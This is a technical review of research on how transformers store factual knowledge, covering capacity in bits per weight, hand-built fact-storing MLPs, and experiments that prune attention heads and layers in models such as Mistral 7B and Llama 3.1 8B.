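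The value weights $W_V$, which belong to the OV circuit, were trainable in all four models. Frozen-QK and MixiT therefore test whether memorisation needs learned attention patterns, but not whether a head's value weights store any of the pairs. Frozen-MLP is a closer test of that. It memorised about 50,000 pairs, compared with about 500 expected from guessing, and must have stored them in its attention weights, its embeddings or both.

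Freezing queries and keys also reduced capacity, but with wider layers, Frozen-QK and MixiT both memorised all the pairs. Dong and colleagues prove that a layer with frozen random queries and keys can approximate any continuous function of a text whose output at each position depends only on that position and earlier ones, provided the rest of the layer is large enough and suitably chosen.

### Bits per weight, with and without MLPs

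Training a transformer without MLPs shows what attention can learn to store on its own. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) did this in *Physics of Language Models*, as part of a larger study of capacity. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and wrote biographies from sentence templates. Apart from the name, a biography contains about 47.6 bits of information. They used a trained model's losses on the names and attributes to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored, then divided that by its number of weights.

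GPT-2 models with between one million and half a billion weights reached about 2 bits per weight after each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training, usually in new wording. None exceeded 2.3. At 2 bits per weight, a model with 100 million weights could hold nearly four million biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li also checked that the models could answer questions about the people after some training on questions, so the figure measures more than the ability to recite the training text.

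Shrinking the MLPs to a quarter of their size or removing them left the ratio at about 2. A model without MLPs has fewer weights and therefore stores fewer facts in total, but each remaining weight stores about as much as before. Some of that information may be in the embeddings. They can't attach a biography to each separate name, though, because the invented people share 400 first names, 400 middle names and 1,000 surnames. Among a million people, about 1,000 have any given surname. The model has to combine the parts of a name to identify the person, and without MLPs only the attention layers can do that.

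The result depends on long training. After 100 exposures, standard models stored about 1 bit per weight. Shrinking the MLPs to a quarter still made almost no difference, but removing them lowered this figure by a factor of more than 1.5. MLPs therefore seem to help a model memorise facts that appear less often in training, while attention can compensate for their absence given enough repetition. In an ordinary model, which has both, training might put most facts in the MLPs because MLPs learn facts faster. Allen-Zhu and Li did not test this, since they measured how much each model stored rather than where.

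They also compressed trained models by rounding every weight, including all those that stored the facts. Rounding from 16 bits to 8 had a negligible effect on capacity, even in models that had reached the 2-bit limit, but rounding to 4 bits reduced it by more than half. The 8-bit result is a counterexample to the first premise of the argument from compression, which holds that compressing a store destroys many of its facts. Whether compression destroys many facts depends on how strong it is and how much unused precision or redundancy the weights have.

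A capacity measured in bits per weight also hides large differences between kinds of weight. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, searched for the smallest one-layer model that could learn every fact in a random table. The prompts contained only a subject and one of three relations, each a single token, and the model had to name the object. For tables of 45 to 49,920 facts, the required width $d$ closely followed

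$$d = 2.756 \ln(N + 80.6) - 10.09,$$

where $N$ is the number of facts. Capacity thus grew exponentially with width. A model of width 19 was enough for the largest table.

The exponential growth is possible because each new subject adds its own embedding. At the largest size, the attention and MLP layers together had only 4,617 weights, while the embedding table had about 316,000, or 99% of the total. The table of facts contained about 700,000 bits, but the attention and MLP layers could hold only 148,000, even at a full 32 bits per weight. Most of the information must therefore have been in the embeddings, as in the construction by Ravfogel and colleagues. Counting all the weights, Basareh and colleagues found between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per weight for tables of 1,560 facts or more, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure.

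Models with fewer subject embeddings needed larger layers to store the same number of facts. When Basareh and colleagues kept the number of facts at 9,216 but moved from 9,216 subjects with one relation to 96 subjects with 96 relations, the required width rose from 6 to 45. At width 45, the attention and MLP layers held about three quarters of the weights. Facts may therefore survive attention compression in a model with one token per subject because they are stored in the embedding table. That result would be weak evidence about a model that has to build its subjects from several tokens.

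Adding layers was less effective than adding width. At a width of 8, the largest table a model could learn grew more slowly than the number of layers, up to 16 layers. The deeper models may have needed more training, since they typically used 77% to 91% of the allowed steps before converging, compared with 51% for one layer. The width results also depended on training. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the number of attention and MLP weights had to grow faster than the number of facts. Models in experiments like these can therefore fail to memorise facts because of poor training as well as limited capacity.

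### MLPs built to hold chosen facts

In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues at Stanford (2025) wrote the facts into an MLP themselves. They start with a gated MLP that returns one chosen number for each key. Suppose the key is (1, −1, 0) and the number is 7. The gate keeps only positive entries, giving (1, 0, 0), which selects the first hidden unit. That unit's other weights are (0, −7, 4), and their product with the key is 7. The key (1, 0, −1) selects the same unit, but the product is −4, so one unit can give a separate answer for each key that selects it. For more general keys, Dugan and colleagues choose the gate weights at random and solve a set of linear equations for the others.

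Repeating this for every entry of a long answer vector would take too many weights. But the MLP only has to make the right answer score highest, so it can produce a short code and expand it with a random matrix. When the answer vectors are well spread out, the code's length only needs to grow with the logarithm of the number of answers. For $F$ facts with $F$ possible answers, the number of weights then grows as $F \log F$, the slowest growth possible if each weight stores a fixed number of bits.

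*MLPs are Hebbians* gives a simpler recipe, which needs no equations to solve. It fixes two random matrices $A$ and $G$ and stores the facts in a third, $B$:

$$\phi(x) = (Ax) \odot (Gx), \qquad B = \sum_i v_i\, \phi(k_i)^\top, \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x) = B\,\phi(x).$$

Here the vectors are columns, $k_i$ is the key for fact $i$ and $v_i$ is its answer. $B$ is a linear associative memory like the one in the countries-and-capitals example, except that it uses $\phi(k_i)$ as the key. Up to a scale factor and some random error, the dot product of $\phi(k_i)$ and $\phi(k_j)$ is the square of the dot product of $k_i$ and $k_j$. The overlap of 0.6 between France and Peru would fall to about 0.36, and an overlap of 0.1 to about 0.01, so the facts interfere less. This recipe also needs on the order of $F \log F$ weights, but even an improved version needs 6 to 10 times as many weights as an MLP trained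 by gradient descent to store the same number of facts.

To use such an MLP, a transformer has to find the subject in a prompt and pass it on. In the Stanford group's recall task, the prompt contains one key among meaningless tokens, and the model must give the matching value at the end. The group inserted a finished MLP, froze it and trained the rest of a one-layer transformer around it. *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, by Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, explains that this at first required several changes to the architecture. They removed the residual connections so that information could not bypass the MLP. They also fixed the attention layer's value and output matrices to the identity, because they thought the attention weights might otherwise store the facts. It was therefore partly a design choice that attention found the subject while the MLP stored the facts.

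The task also shows how damage to attention could prevent a model from recalling facts that its MLP still stores. Attention passes on a copy of the key with some of the meaningless tokens mixed in, and the error grows as the prompt gets longer. An MLP counts as storing a table if each right answer outscores all the others, however narrowly. *MLPs are Hebbians* reports that accuracy inside the transformer lagged behind until the narrowest lead was well above zero. In *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues put the tolerable error at about $\sqrt{d/(F \log F)}$. At a fixed width, storing four times as many facts therefore cuts the tolerable error by slightly more than half. If compression makes a head less precise, a nearly full MLP could start giving wrong answers even with its weights unchanged.

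The group then took a one-layer transformer that had learned to use a frozen MLP storing who wrote each book, and replaced that MLP with one holding a revised table, without retraining anything. The editing score combines three measures: whether changed facts get the new answer, whether they still get it when the prompt is reworded, and whether other facts keep their old answers. With 10% of the facts changed, the swap scored 0.999. AlphaEdit, the best of the existing methods, adjusts the weights already in the model and scored 0.550. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by only 2% on tokens unrelated to the facts.

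This recovery is far more complete than the one in Nguyen's hybrid, and it meets the definition of storage almost perfectly. But Nguyen's models could store strings in either kind of layer, while the Stanford transformer learned to rely on an MLP that already contained the answers. The Stanford result shows that attention can act as a router for a replaceable store, but Nguyen's partial recovery is better evidence about what ordinary training produces.

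### From invented facts to natural text

Dong and colleagues also trained three of their four models on natural text. On Wikipedia articles, the loss per token was 2.78 for the standard transformer, 3.07 for Frozen-QK and 3.73 for MixiT. On educational web pages, it was 3.05, 3.16 and 4.08. Attention that adapts to the text is therefore useful for ordinary language, even when its query and key matrices are random. The comparison did not include Frozen-MLP, so it does not measure what trained MLPs contribute. Loss also depends on grammar, style and repetition, so it could rise only slightly even if the model lost many rare facts.

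When a model has no MLPs, gradient descent on natural text can train its attention weights to store associations as well as route information. The attention-only models of Elhage and colleagues learned such associations, and one of them linked "Israel" to "Knesset". Apart from attention, these models could store associations only in their embeddings, so they don't show how much attention stores when MLPs are available.

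Tests on invented facts may also understate what attention contributes to real ones. A random table has no regularities, so a model has to store every answer separately. Real relations often have structure, and Basareh and colleagues found that models could use it. Tables with symmetric relations, such as "sibling of", or with relations built from two others, such as "grandmother of", needed narrower models than random tables of the same size. A single OV matrix could likewise cover many pairs that follow a regular pattern, and a test on random pairs would miss this.

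The capacity figures are even harder to transfer. Natural text mixes facts that appear thousands of times with facts that appear only a few times, and with much that isn't worth storing. Allen-Zhu and Li imitated this by making seven eighths of the training text useless. Capacity fell by a factor of 20 for facts with 100 exposures, but by a factor of only 1.3 for facts with 1,000. Marking the useful passages with a special token reduced the 20-fold loss to twofold. A large model trained on web text may therefore store much less than 2 bits of useful knowledge per weight. The long training that allowed attention to match MLPs in the biography experiments is also unrealistic for rare facts.

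Depth is another difference. The swaps by Nguyen and the Stanford group used models with a single attention layer followed by an MLP, which suits a division between fetching and storing. In a deep model, attention layers also come after MLPs and can use their output. Garcia and colleagues list as an open question how attention and MLP layers work together to store knowledge in deep models.

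## Removing heads and attention layers from trained models

Large pretrained models are deeper than these small transformers, but nobody chose which facts they learned. Researchers have therefore studied them mostly by removing some attention heads or whole attention layers, usually without retraining, and measuring how well the rest of the model works.

### Head pruning in translation and classification

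Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from an English-to-French translation model with 16 heads in each attention layer. They also removed heads from a BERT model with 12 layers of 12 heads, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

To decide which heads to remove, they multiplied each head's output $A_h$ by a number $\xi_h$, equal to 1 in the intact model, and calculated how strongly the loss $\mathcal{L}$ reacts to a small change in it:

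$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h} \right| = \mathbb{E}_x \left| A_h(x)^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial A_h(x)} \right| .$$

Taking the absolute value prevents examples where the head helps from cancelling out examples where it hurts. The score takes little compute, since one forward and one backward pass per example give it for every head. But it is a slope at $\xi_h = 1$, so it only approximates the effect of removing the head, which sets $\xi_h$ to 0. It is also computed with all the other heads still in place.

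Michel and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring heads first and could remove 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% in BERT without noticeable harm. Beyond that, performance dropped sharply. Voita and colleagues also found redundant heads in translation models in 2019, and *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models* (2024) treats such redundancy as well known.

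Translation and sentence comparison are weak tests of factual knowledge because the input contains the sentences to translate or compare. A model could forget that Paris is the capital of France and still translate a sentence about Paris correctly. Translation requires stored associations between English and French words, but the usual score, BLEU, measures overlap with a human translation and doesn't identify which associations the model has lost.

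The results fit the view that heads route information. In the translation model, some attention layers connect the French output to the English input. Keeping only the best head in the last of these layers lowered the model's BLEU score of 36 by 13.6 points, while most other layers worked almost as well with one head as with 16.

### Scoring a layer by how little it changes its input

Later work on language models removed whole attention layers. He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Transformers?*, chose the layers by comparing the residual stream before and after each one. If $X$ is the stream before an attention layer and $Y$ is the stream after the layer has added its output, the layer's importance is

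$$S = 1 - \cos(X, Y), \qquad Y = X + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LayerNorm}(X)),$$

where LayerNorm rescales the stream before the layer reads it. They averaged this over sample texts and deleted the layers with the lowest scores in a single step, without retraining. Most of the deleted layers were in the deeper part of the network, though not at the very end.

If a layer's output is at right angles to the stream and $r$ times as long, then $S = 1 - 1/\sqrt{1 + r^2}$, which is 0.29 for $r = 1$ and only 0.005 for $r = 0.1$. The score therefore measures how much a layer changes the stream's direction on typical text. A layer that writes a country's capital into the stream only when the text mentions that country would leave most positions nearly unchanged, so it could get a low score even if some facts depended on it.

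The 2026 journal version, *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping*, reports that attention layers look redundant even in randomly initialised models, which have learned no facts. It attributes the redundancy to sparse attention patterns, overly similar token vectors, and attention outputs that are small relative to the residual stream. A layer's low importance score is therefore partly a result of the architecture.

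The deletions themselves are more informative. He and colleagues removed eight of the 32 attention layers from Mistral 7B and, separately, eight of its 32 MLP layers. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

| Test | Full model | Without 8 attention layers | Without 8 MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight tests | 70.3 | 69.8 | 53.4 |
| MMLU | 62.5 | 62.2 | 53.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 61.5 | 60.2 | 36.7 |
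| HellaSwag | 83.2 | 82.3 | 33.6 |
| RTE | 66.8 | 66.8 | 66.8 |

*Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) reports that the journal version's average without the attention layers is 69.7. HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description, accounts for more than a third of the total loss from removing MLPs. None of the eight tests measures free recall. MMLU and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, are closer to factual knowledge, but both are multiple-choice. RTE and one other test supply the relevant text in the prompt.

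Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *A Deeper Look at Depth Pruning of LLMs*, similarly removed up to 33% of Mistral 7B's attention layers without lowering its MMLU score. According to Tropeano and colleagues, the same work found that removing four MLP layers cut the score from over 60% to below 30%. But He and colleagues measured 61.7% after removing four MLP layers from Mistral 7B. The two groups may have removed different layers, but in any case the number of layers removed is a poor predictor of how far the score falls.

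### Counting weights instead of layers

Mistral 7B's layers have the same dimensions as those of Llama 3 8B, so eight attention layers hold about 0.34 billion weights and eight MLP layers about 1.41 billion. Deleting all 32 attention layers would remove 1.34 billion weights, fewer than deleting eight MLP layers.

He et al. tried removing different numbers of layers, and some pairs of results are much closer to an equal budget. The weight counts below follow from each model's dimensions.

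| Model | Removed | Weights removed | Average accuracy | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Nothing | 0 | 70.3 | 62.5 |
| | 12 attention layers | 0.50 billion | 67.3 | 59.4 |
| | 4 MLP layers | 0.70 billion | 66.9 | 61.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | Nothing | 0 | 68.2 | 55.1 |
| | 16 attention layers | 1.68 billion | 66.1 | 48.2 |
| | 8 MLP layers | 1.70 billion | 61.9 | 54.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | Nothing | 0 | 73.9 | 68.5 |
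| | 40 attention layers | 6.04 billion | 71.5 | 66.2 |
| | 8 MLP layers | 5.64 billion | 72.5 | 68.7 |

Removing attention layers lowered average accuracy less than removing MLP layers in Llama 2 13B, slightly more in Llama 2 70B, and about as much in Mistral. It lowered MMLU scores more in all three models. These differences depend on the exact number of layers removed. Llama 2 13B scored higher on MMLU without 20 attention layers (51.5) than without 16, and Llama 2 70B kept almost its full score without 32 (68.4). Still, these results don't support the claim that MLP weights matter more than attention weights for exam questions.

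They also don't show that attention stores the answers. Each MMLU question has four lettered options, so the model has to match the right option to its letter and carry that letter to the end of the prompt. Removing attention could disrupt this routing while leaving the knowledge intact.

Tyukin, Dovonon and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It*, found the same difference between MMLU and the average. They removed either the attention or the MLPs from roughly the last third of Llama 2 7B's layers. Average accuracy over four tests fell from 54.3 to 52.5 without the attention and to 43.4 without the MLPs. But MMLU fell further without the attention (from 46.6 to 39.4) than without the MLPs (to 43.9), although the MLPs held twice as many weights.

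That order reversed when Tyukin and colleagues kept the final layer intact and removed parts only from the layers before it. Llama 2 13B scored 50.3 on MMLU without the attention in those layers, but 20.4 without the MLPs, which is worse than guessing. The researchers suggest that the final layer can't properly process the altered input it receives. These figures may be unreliable, because the scores given for the other three tests are identical to those for removing whole layers, which may be a copying error.

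A search that can remove both attention and MLP layers tends to remove mostly attention. When *FinerCut* (2024) removed 25% of all layers, most of those removed were attention layers, including every one from layer 18 to layer 28 of Llama 3 8B. But the 25% is a share of layers, so removing an attention layer counts as much as removing an MLP layer more than four times its size. A search that had to remove a fixed number of weights might remove different layers.

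A fair comparison between deleting attention and deleting MLP units would remove the same number of weights in each case. In Mistral 7B, deleting all the attention in certain layers could be compared with deleting 24% of the MLP units in the same layers. The method for choosing what to delete would also have to be equally good for both. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy in Large Language Models* tested seven search algorithms on three families of models and found that the layers selected depended on the objective used to judge the damage. A ranking based on general text may therefore not suit factual recall.

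The comparison would also need questions that the intact model answers correctly without being given answer choices, and a measure of general damage, such as the loss on ordinary text. If the two deletions raised that loss equally but one caused the model to miss far more of the questions, the difference would be evidence of an effect specific to facts. Brief retraining on text without the tested facts could then repair some of the general damage without teaching the model the answers again.

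### Changes behind a stable accuracy

Tropeano and colleagues used He's method to remove up to 16 attention layers, one at a time, from five models. They tested each model on eight datasets after every removal. ARC Easy, a set of four-option science questions, gave the following accuracies in per cent:

| Model | Full model | Without 8 attention layers | Without 12 | Without 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
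| Mistral 7B | 80.9 | 79.8 | 76.1 | 59.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 76.3 | 74.2 | 71.5 | 61.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.5 | 80.6 | 78.1 | 56.4 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 83.5 | 77.8 | 63.2 | 57.6 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 80.5 | 73.5 | 63.5 | 54.2 |

The two Qwen models, which are newer, lost accuracy sooner than the others. Results on Mistral and Llama may therefore overstate how many attention layers other models can lose.

Some of the stable scores in this study carry little information. The intact Llama 2 7B was already guessing on SST-2, a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. It scored 49.4% with all its layers and 49.1% no matter how many attention layers were removed. On another set of film reviews, removing a single layer raised its accuracy from 62% to 78%. Tropeano and colleagues suggest that tests with one-word answers are unstable because a small change in one token's score can alter the result.

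They also measured calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. Removing attention layers tended to worsen calibration in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, often while accuracy was still stable. The exceptions were mostly Qwen models.

Another measure used LIME and Kernel SHAP, two standard explanation methods that rank the words of a prompt by their influence on the model's answer. If the ranking is faithful to what the model computes, deleting the top words should sharply reduce the model's confidence. In Llama 2 7B, on yes-or-no questions about a passage, confidence fell by an average of 0.28 in the full model but only 0.11 with eight attention layers removed. Removing the layers barely changed accuracy, which went from 77.7% to 76.5%. Tropeano and colleagues point out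 that part of the difference in confidence loss may come from lower confidence overall, since confidence that starts lower has less room to fall.

These results mean that a model can still answer a factual question correctly after pruning has weakened its knowledge of the fact. If the probability of "Paris" drops from 0.9 to 0.4 and every other answer stays below 0.3, a test that counts correct answers will show no change. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025) saw a similar gap in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, where they removed whole layers, including the MLPs. In the 2024 version of their paper, MMLU scores held up under heavy pruning, while the loss on ordinary web text rose steadily with every layer removed.

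### Free answers, capitals and arithmetic

Free recall suffers more than multiple choice. Liu and Liu (2025), in *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling*, deleted the query and key matrices from the top eight of the 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B. A head without queries and keys can't choose where to look, so each position applies the value and output matrices to its own vector:

$$H \leftarrow H + \alpha\, H W_V W_O .$$

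The OV circuits remain, but they can no longer read other positions. The factor $\alpha$ corrects the size of the output, which changes when a head stops averaging over many positions. Liu and Liu chose $\alpha$ separately for each layer by trying values from 0 to 1 and keeping the one that gave the best predictions on Wikipedia text.

| Test | Full model | Pruned, $\alpha = 1$ | Pruned, $\alpha$ chosen by search |
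|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (free answers) | 70.6 | 12.4 | 61.5 |
| NaturalQuestions (free answers) | 27.7 | 3.2 | 22.0 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 65.3 | 58.7 | 64.8 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 49.7 | 1.3 | 36.2 |

Without rescaling, the model kept about 84% of its guessing-corrected MMLU score but only 18% of its TriviaQA score. Someone looking only at MMLU would have concluded that most of the model's knowledge was still accessible.

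A pruned model can fail to give answers that are still stored in its weights. The two pruned versions lack the same matrices and differ only in eight scaling factors, but changing those factors raised the TriviaQA score by 49 points. Eight scaling factors can't contain the answers to thousands of trivia questions, so most of the answers that disappeared at $\alpha = 1$ must still have been in the model's weights. Badly scaled attention outputs had kept the model from giving them.

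The remaining loss of nine points is harder to interpret. The search set $\alpha$ to zero in three of the eight layers and to 0.1 or 0.2 in four others, which removed most of the OV circuits' output. Those circuits may have stored some of the missing answers. The heads may also have moved answers from the subject's position to the end of the prompt, or the rescaled model may still have been somewhat disrupted.

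Knowledge of capitals seems to survive the loss of upper attention layers especially well. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) asked three 32-layer models for the capitals of 194 countries, skipping attention in every layer above a chosen point but keeping the MLPs. The models did as well as before when the skipping started after about 20 to 25 layers, but accuracy collapsed when it started much earlier.

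Another of their experiments helps explain why. They gave the model the question "What is the capital of Italy?" and, at one layer, replaced the vectors for "Italy" with those for "France" from a separate run. This changed the answer to Paris when the layer was in the lower two thirds of the network, but in the top third the model still answered Rome. By then, attention had already copied the necessary information from the country's name to later positions, so the upper attention layers had little left to copy.

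The attention layers that can be removed thus mostly come after this transfer. Liu and Liu found that removing queries and keys from the bottom eight layers, without rescaling, reduced MMLU accuracy to 23%, about the level of guessing, compared with 59% when they were removed from the top eight. Deleting upper layers tests whether those layers store facts, but it leaves in place the attention that first gathers and combines the words of a question. If lower layers are deleted instead, so much else is destroyed that the result is weak evidence about whether they store facts.

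Skipping upper attention reduced accuracy on sums such as "1+2=" to chance in all of Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's tests. They ran these tests on Llemma 7B because their other three models were poor at arithmetic, so the contrast with capitals could be due to the model rather than the task. Liu and Liu's results make that less likely. When they used an older method to remove a quarter of the heads throughout Llama 3.1 8B, its score fell from 70.6 to 57.1 on TriviaQA, but from 49.7 to 2.6 on GSM8K.

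A pruned model has many more chances to make a mistake on GSM8K, where solutions can run to 256 tokens, than on trivia questions, where answers usually end within 16. The single-digit sums do not have this problem, because their answers are one digit long. Together, the two studies suggest that arithmetic depends more on attention late in the network than recalling a capital does. To do a sum, the model has to combine several numbers from the prompt, while a question about a capital requires little beyond the country and the relation.

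### How the rest of a model can compensate

A model may still recall a fact after losing a part that helped store it. Suppose three heads each add 2 to the score of "Paris" and the best wrong answer scores 3. Paris scores 6 with all three heads and 4 with any one removed, so the model still answers correctly. Removing two heads lowers the score to 2, and the model gives the wrong answer. An experimenter who removed one head at a time might conclude that none of them mattered, although each held part of the association.

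Michel and colleagues removed the 96 self-attention heads in the translation model's encoder one at a time. Only eight of the removals changed translation quality significantly, and four of those improved it. Yet pruning more than about 20% of the heads in the whole model caused a sharp decline. He and colleagues removed attention layers from Llama 3 8B in order of importance, starting with the least important. Removing 12 layers lowered the model's MMLU score by 1.6 points, and removing four more lowered it by another 25.7. The last four may have mattered more than the others. The layers may also have been compensating for one another until too few were left.

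In the Paris example, the surviving heads do exactly what they did before, but heads can also change their behavior to compensate for a removed head. Some heads, called backup heads, contribute little while another head works but take over when it is removed. This is possible because removing a head's output changes the residual stream that later heads read, which can change where they attend and what they write. The Hydra effect is a similar response between layers, in which deleting one attention layer makes a later layer contribute more to the answer.

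Gromov and colleagues reason that if a model still answers common questions without a layer, the layer's weights are "not necessary for storing the knowledge needed to answer those questions." They are right about necessity, but an unnecessary layer may still store facts that are also stored elsewhere. They could remove about half of the layers in Llama 2 70B, along with their MLPs, before its performance collapsed. If being removable proved that a layer stored no facts, those MLPs would store none either.

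*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that deleting any one layer except the first barely affected how well a model predicted text. Treating this as evidence about storage would lead to an even stranger conclusion, that only the first layer could store anything the model had learned.

*Learning to Forget Attention* (2026) measured redundancy without removing anything, by training linear probes to predict an attention layer's output from the residual stream just before it. On a scale where 1 means fully predictable, GPT-2 scored 0.84 overall and GPT-2 Medium 0.92, with some middle layers reaching 0.97 to 0.99. The paper concludes that attention mostly retrieves information the stream already contains. But a head that stores facts could score just as high. If it attends to the current token, a linear probe could learn the same map from "France"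 to "Paris" as the head's OV circuit. The head would then look redundant even if its weights were the only place in the model that linked the two.

An experimenter can detect compensation by measuring how much each head and MLP adds to the right answer's score before and after a head is deleted. If the deleted head had been adding to that score and other components add more after the deletion, the answer survived because they compensated for its loss. If the head had added nothing, directly or through later layers, the answer's survival is better evidence that the model was not using that head to recall the fact.

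## Which heads multiple-choice knowledge tests depend on

Removing attention layers often lowered MMLU scores more than it lowered the average score on other tests, possibly because MMLU requires a model to retrieve the answer and also output the letter of the matching option. Experiments on individual heads help separate these two abilities.

### Knowing the answer and naming its letter

Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) call the step of matching the right answer to its letter "symbol binding" in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*. They tested it with questions that need no outside knowledge. One prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and offers yellow, grey, blue and pink as options A to D. Every model they tried could name the colour, but some did poorly when they had to give the letter.

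Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, had found a similar gap on MMLU in Google DeepMind's Chinchilla models. The 7B model scored 26% when it had to pick a letter, about the level of guessing, but 32% when it was scored by the text of the answers, so it had some knowledge that scoring by letter missed. The 70B model scored 68% by letter and 65% by text.

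Wiegreffe and colleagues looked for where a model selects an answer letter by running the same question twice, once with the right answer as option A and once as option B. At a given layer, they replaced the vector at the last position in the A run with the one from the B run. In Olmo 7B, an open research model, this changed the answer from A to B at layer 24 and later, but not at earlier layers. The effect came mainly from the attention part of the network. Layer 24 was decisive for both the colour questions and HellaSwag, so it seems to handle letters whatever the question is about.

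In Chinchilla 70B, Lieberum and colleagues identified heads that attend from the last position to the correct letter and copy it to the output. On ordinary MMLU questions, three dimensions were enough to capture the queries, keys and values of such a head. Three dimensions can distinguish four letters but can hold little of the content of thousands of answers. However, this account only partly explained how the heads behaved when random letters replaced A to D.

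### Gather and aggregate heads in Llama 3.1 8B

In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) traced the reading of answer letters to individual heads. They removed layers from the end of Llama 3.1 8B and compared its MMLU score with its average on six tests that they call knowledge-focused, including ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. In those six tests, the model's answer is the option whose full text it assigns the highest probability, so it never names a letter.

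The average on the six tests fell steadily as layers disappeared, even when the MLPs stayed in place and only attention was removed. MMLU hardly changed until 18 of the 32 layers were left, and then dropped sharply with the next removal. Bick and colleagues took the 18-layer model and kept at most one head in each of its last two layers, with all earlier layers intact:

| Head kept in layer 16 | Head kept in layer 17 | MMLU (%) | Knowledge-focused tests (%) |
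|---|---|---|---|
| Gather head | Aggregate head | 66.3 | 39.1 |
| None | Aggregate head | 24.4 | 39.2 |
| Gather head | None | 25.6 | 39.2 |
| None | None | 25.6 | 39.2 |

One of their example questions asks for the central node of a Wi-Fi network and offers (A) WPA, (B) Access Point, (C) WAP and (D) Access Port. Each option ends in a line break, which is a token of its own. At each line break, the gather head attends to the tokens of the option before it and writes a summary of them into the residual stream. At the end of the prompt, after "Answer:", the aggregate head attends to the four line breaks, gives the most weight to the one after "Access Point", and passes on what the model needs to answer "B". The model guesses if either head is missing, because without the gather head the line breaks lack these summaries, and without the aggregate head the summaries don't reach the last position.

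Two further tests support this description. When Bick and colleagues let the gather head read only within each option and the aggregate head read only the line breaks, MMLU accuracy stayed the same. They also gave the full model made-up dictionaries that paired words with numbers and asked for one word's number. With 20 pairs, the full model's accuracy was 85.6%, falling to 76% without the gather head and 62% without the aggregate head. Stored facts can't help with a made-up dictionary, so both heads must help move information from the prompt.

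The experiment doesn't show where the model stores the fact that an access point is the central node. The association that makes the aggregate head favor option B could be in the MLPs, the embeddings or other attention heads.

The steady scores in the table's last column are also weaker evidence than they look. Four of the six knowledge-focused tests have four options and the other two have two, so guessing would average about 33%. The reduced model was already at 39%, so its score had little room to fall before reaching chance.

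Bick and colleagues infer from the reduced model that MMLU requires only limited knowledge. But a model with very little knowledge would struggle to answer two thirds of the questions correctly in an exam on 57 subjects. The missing 14 layers may instead have helped the model use its knowledge to predict ordinary text well. If so, their absence would lower scores more on a test that grades whole answers than on one that requires only a choice among four letters.

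The full model gives a better comparison. Bick and colleagues ranked its heads by how much the removal of each one hurt the dictionary task, then disabled the top 10, 20 or 30 of its 1,024 heads. They also tested the ARC-Challenge questions in a chat format, in which the model has to generate its answer. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Heads disabled | MMLU | Knowledge-focused tests | ARC-Challenge, scored by text | ARC-Challenge, chat |
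|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.1 | 68.5 | 54.9 | 84.3 |
| 10 | 61.9 | 67.1 | 51.6 | 77.1 |
| 20 | 38.1 | 64.8 | 47.3 | 49.3 |
| 30 | 38.7 | 64.4 | 47.9 | 53.6 |

After correction for guessing, the model without 20 heads kept about 30% of its MMLU score but nearly 90% of its score on the knowledge-focused tests. The ARC-Challenge results are even more useful because both formats use the same questions and so require the same facts. Disabling 20 heads lowered the score by 35 points in the chat format but by under 8 points when the experimenters scored the text of the options. Most of the loss in the chat format must therefore come from something other than missing facts. The damaged model may have had trouble reading the options, or the intact model may have reasoned through its answers in the chat format and the damaged one could no longer do so reliably.

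The full model's MMLU score fell, but not to chance as it had in the reduced model. Neither head from the reduced model appears in the published ranking of the 50 most important heads either, so the full model seems to spread letter reading over more heads. The comparison lacks a control with randomly chosen heads. Disabling 20 heads also doubled the model's perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, so the damage extended beyond exam questions.

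### Models that mix attention with recurrent layers

Some models replace most of their attention layers with recurrent layers. A recurrent layer processes a text in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size, whereas an attention layer can access every earlier token. Jamba-Mini-1.6, for example, has 51 billion parameters and 32 layers, of which only four use attention. If an experimenter switches off all the attention in such a model, the recurrent layers can still move some information between positions.

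Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, kept only the heads in Jamba with the most concentrated attention. They measured concentration by the entropy of a head's attention weights,

$$H = -\sum_t a_t \log_2 a_t ,$$

which is 0 for a head that attends to a single token and 3 for one that spreads its attention evenly over eight. With five of the 32 heads left in each attention layer, MMLU fell by about 6 points. With no attention at all, it fell by about 42. On GLUE, a set of language tests such as judging whether one sentence implies another, the model lost 9.1 points with five heads and 6.6 with none.

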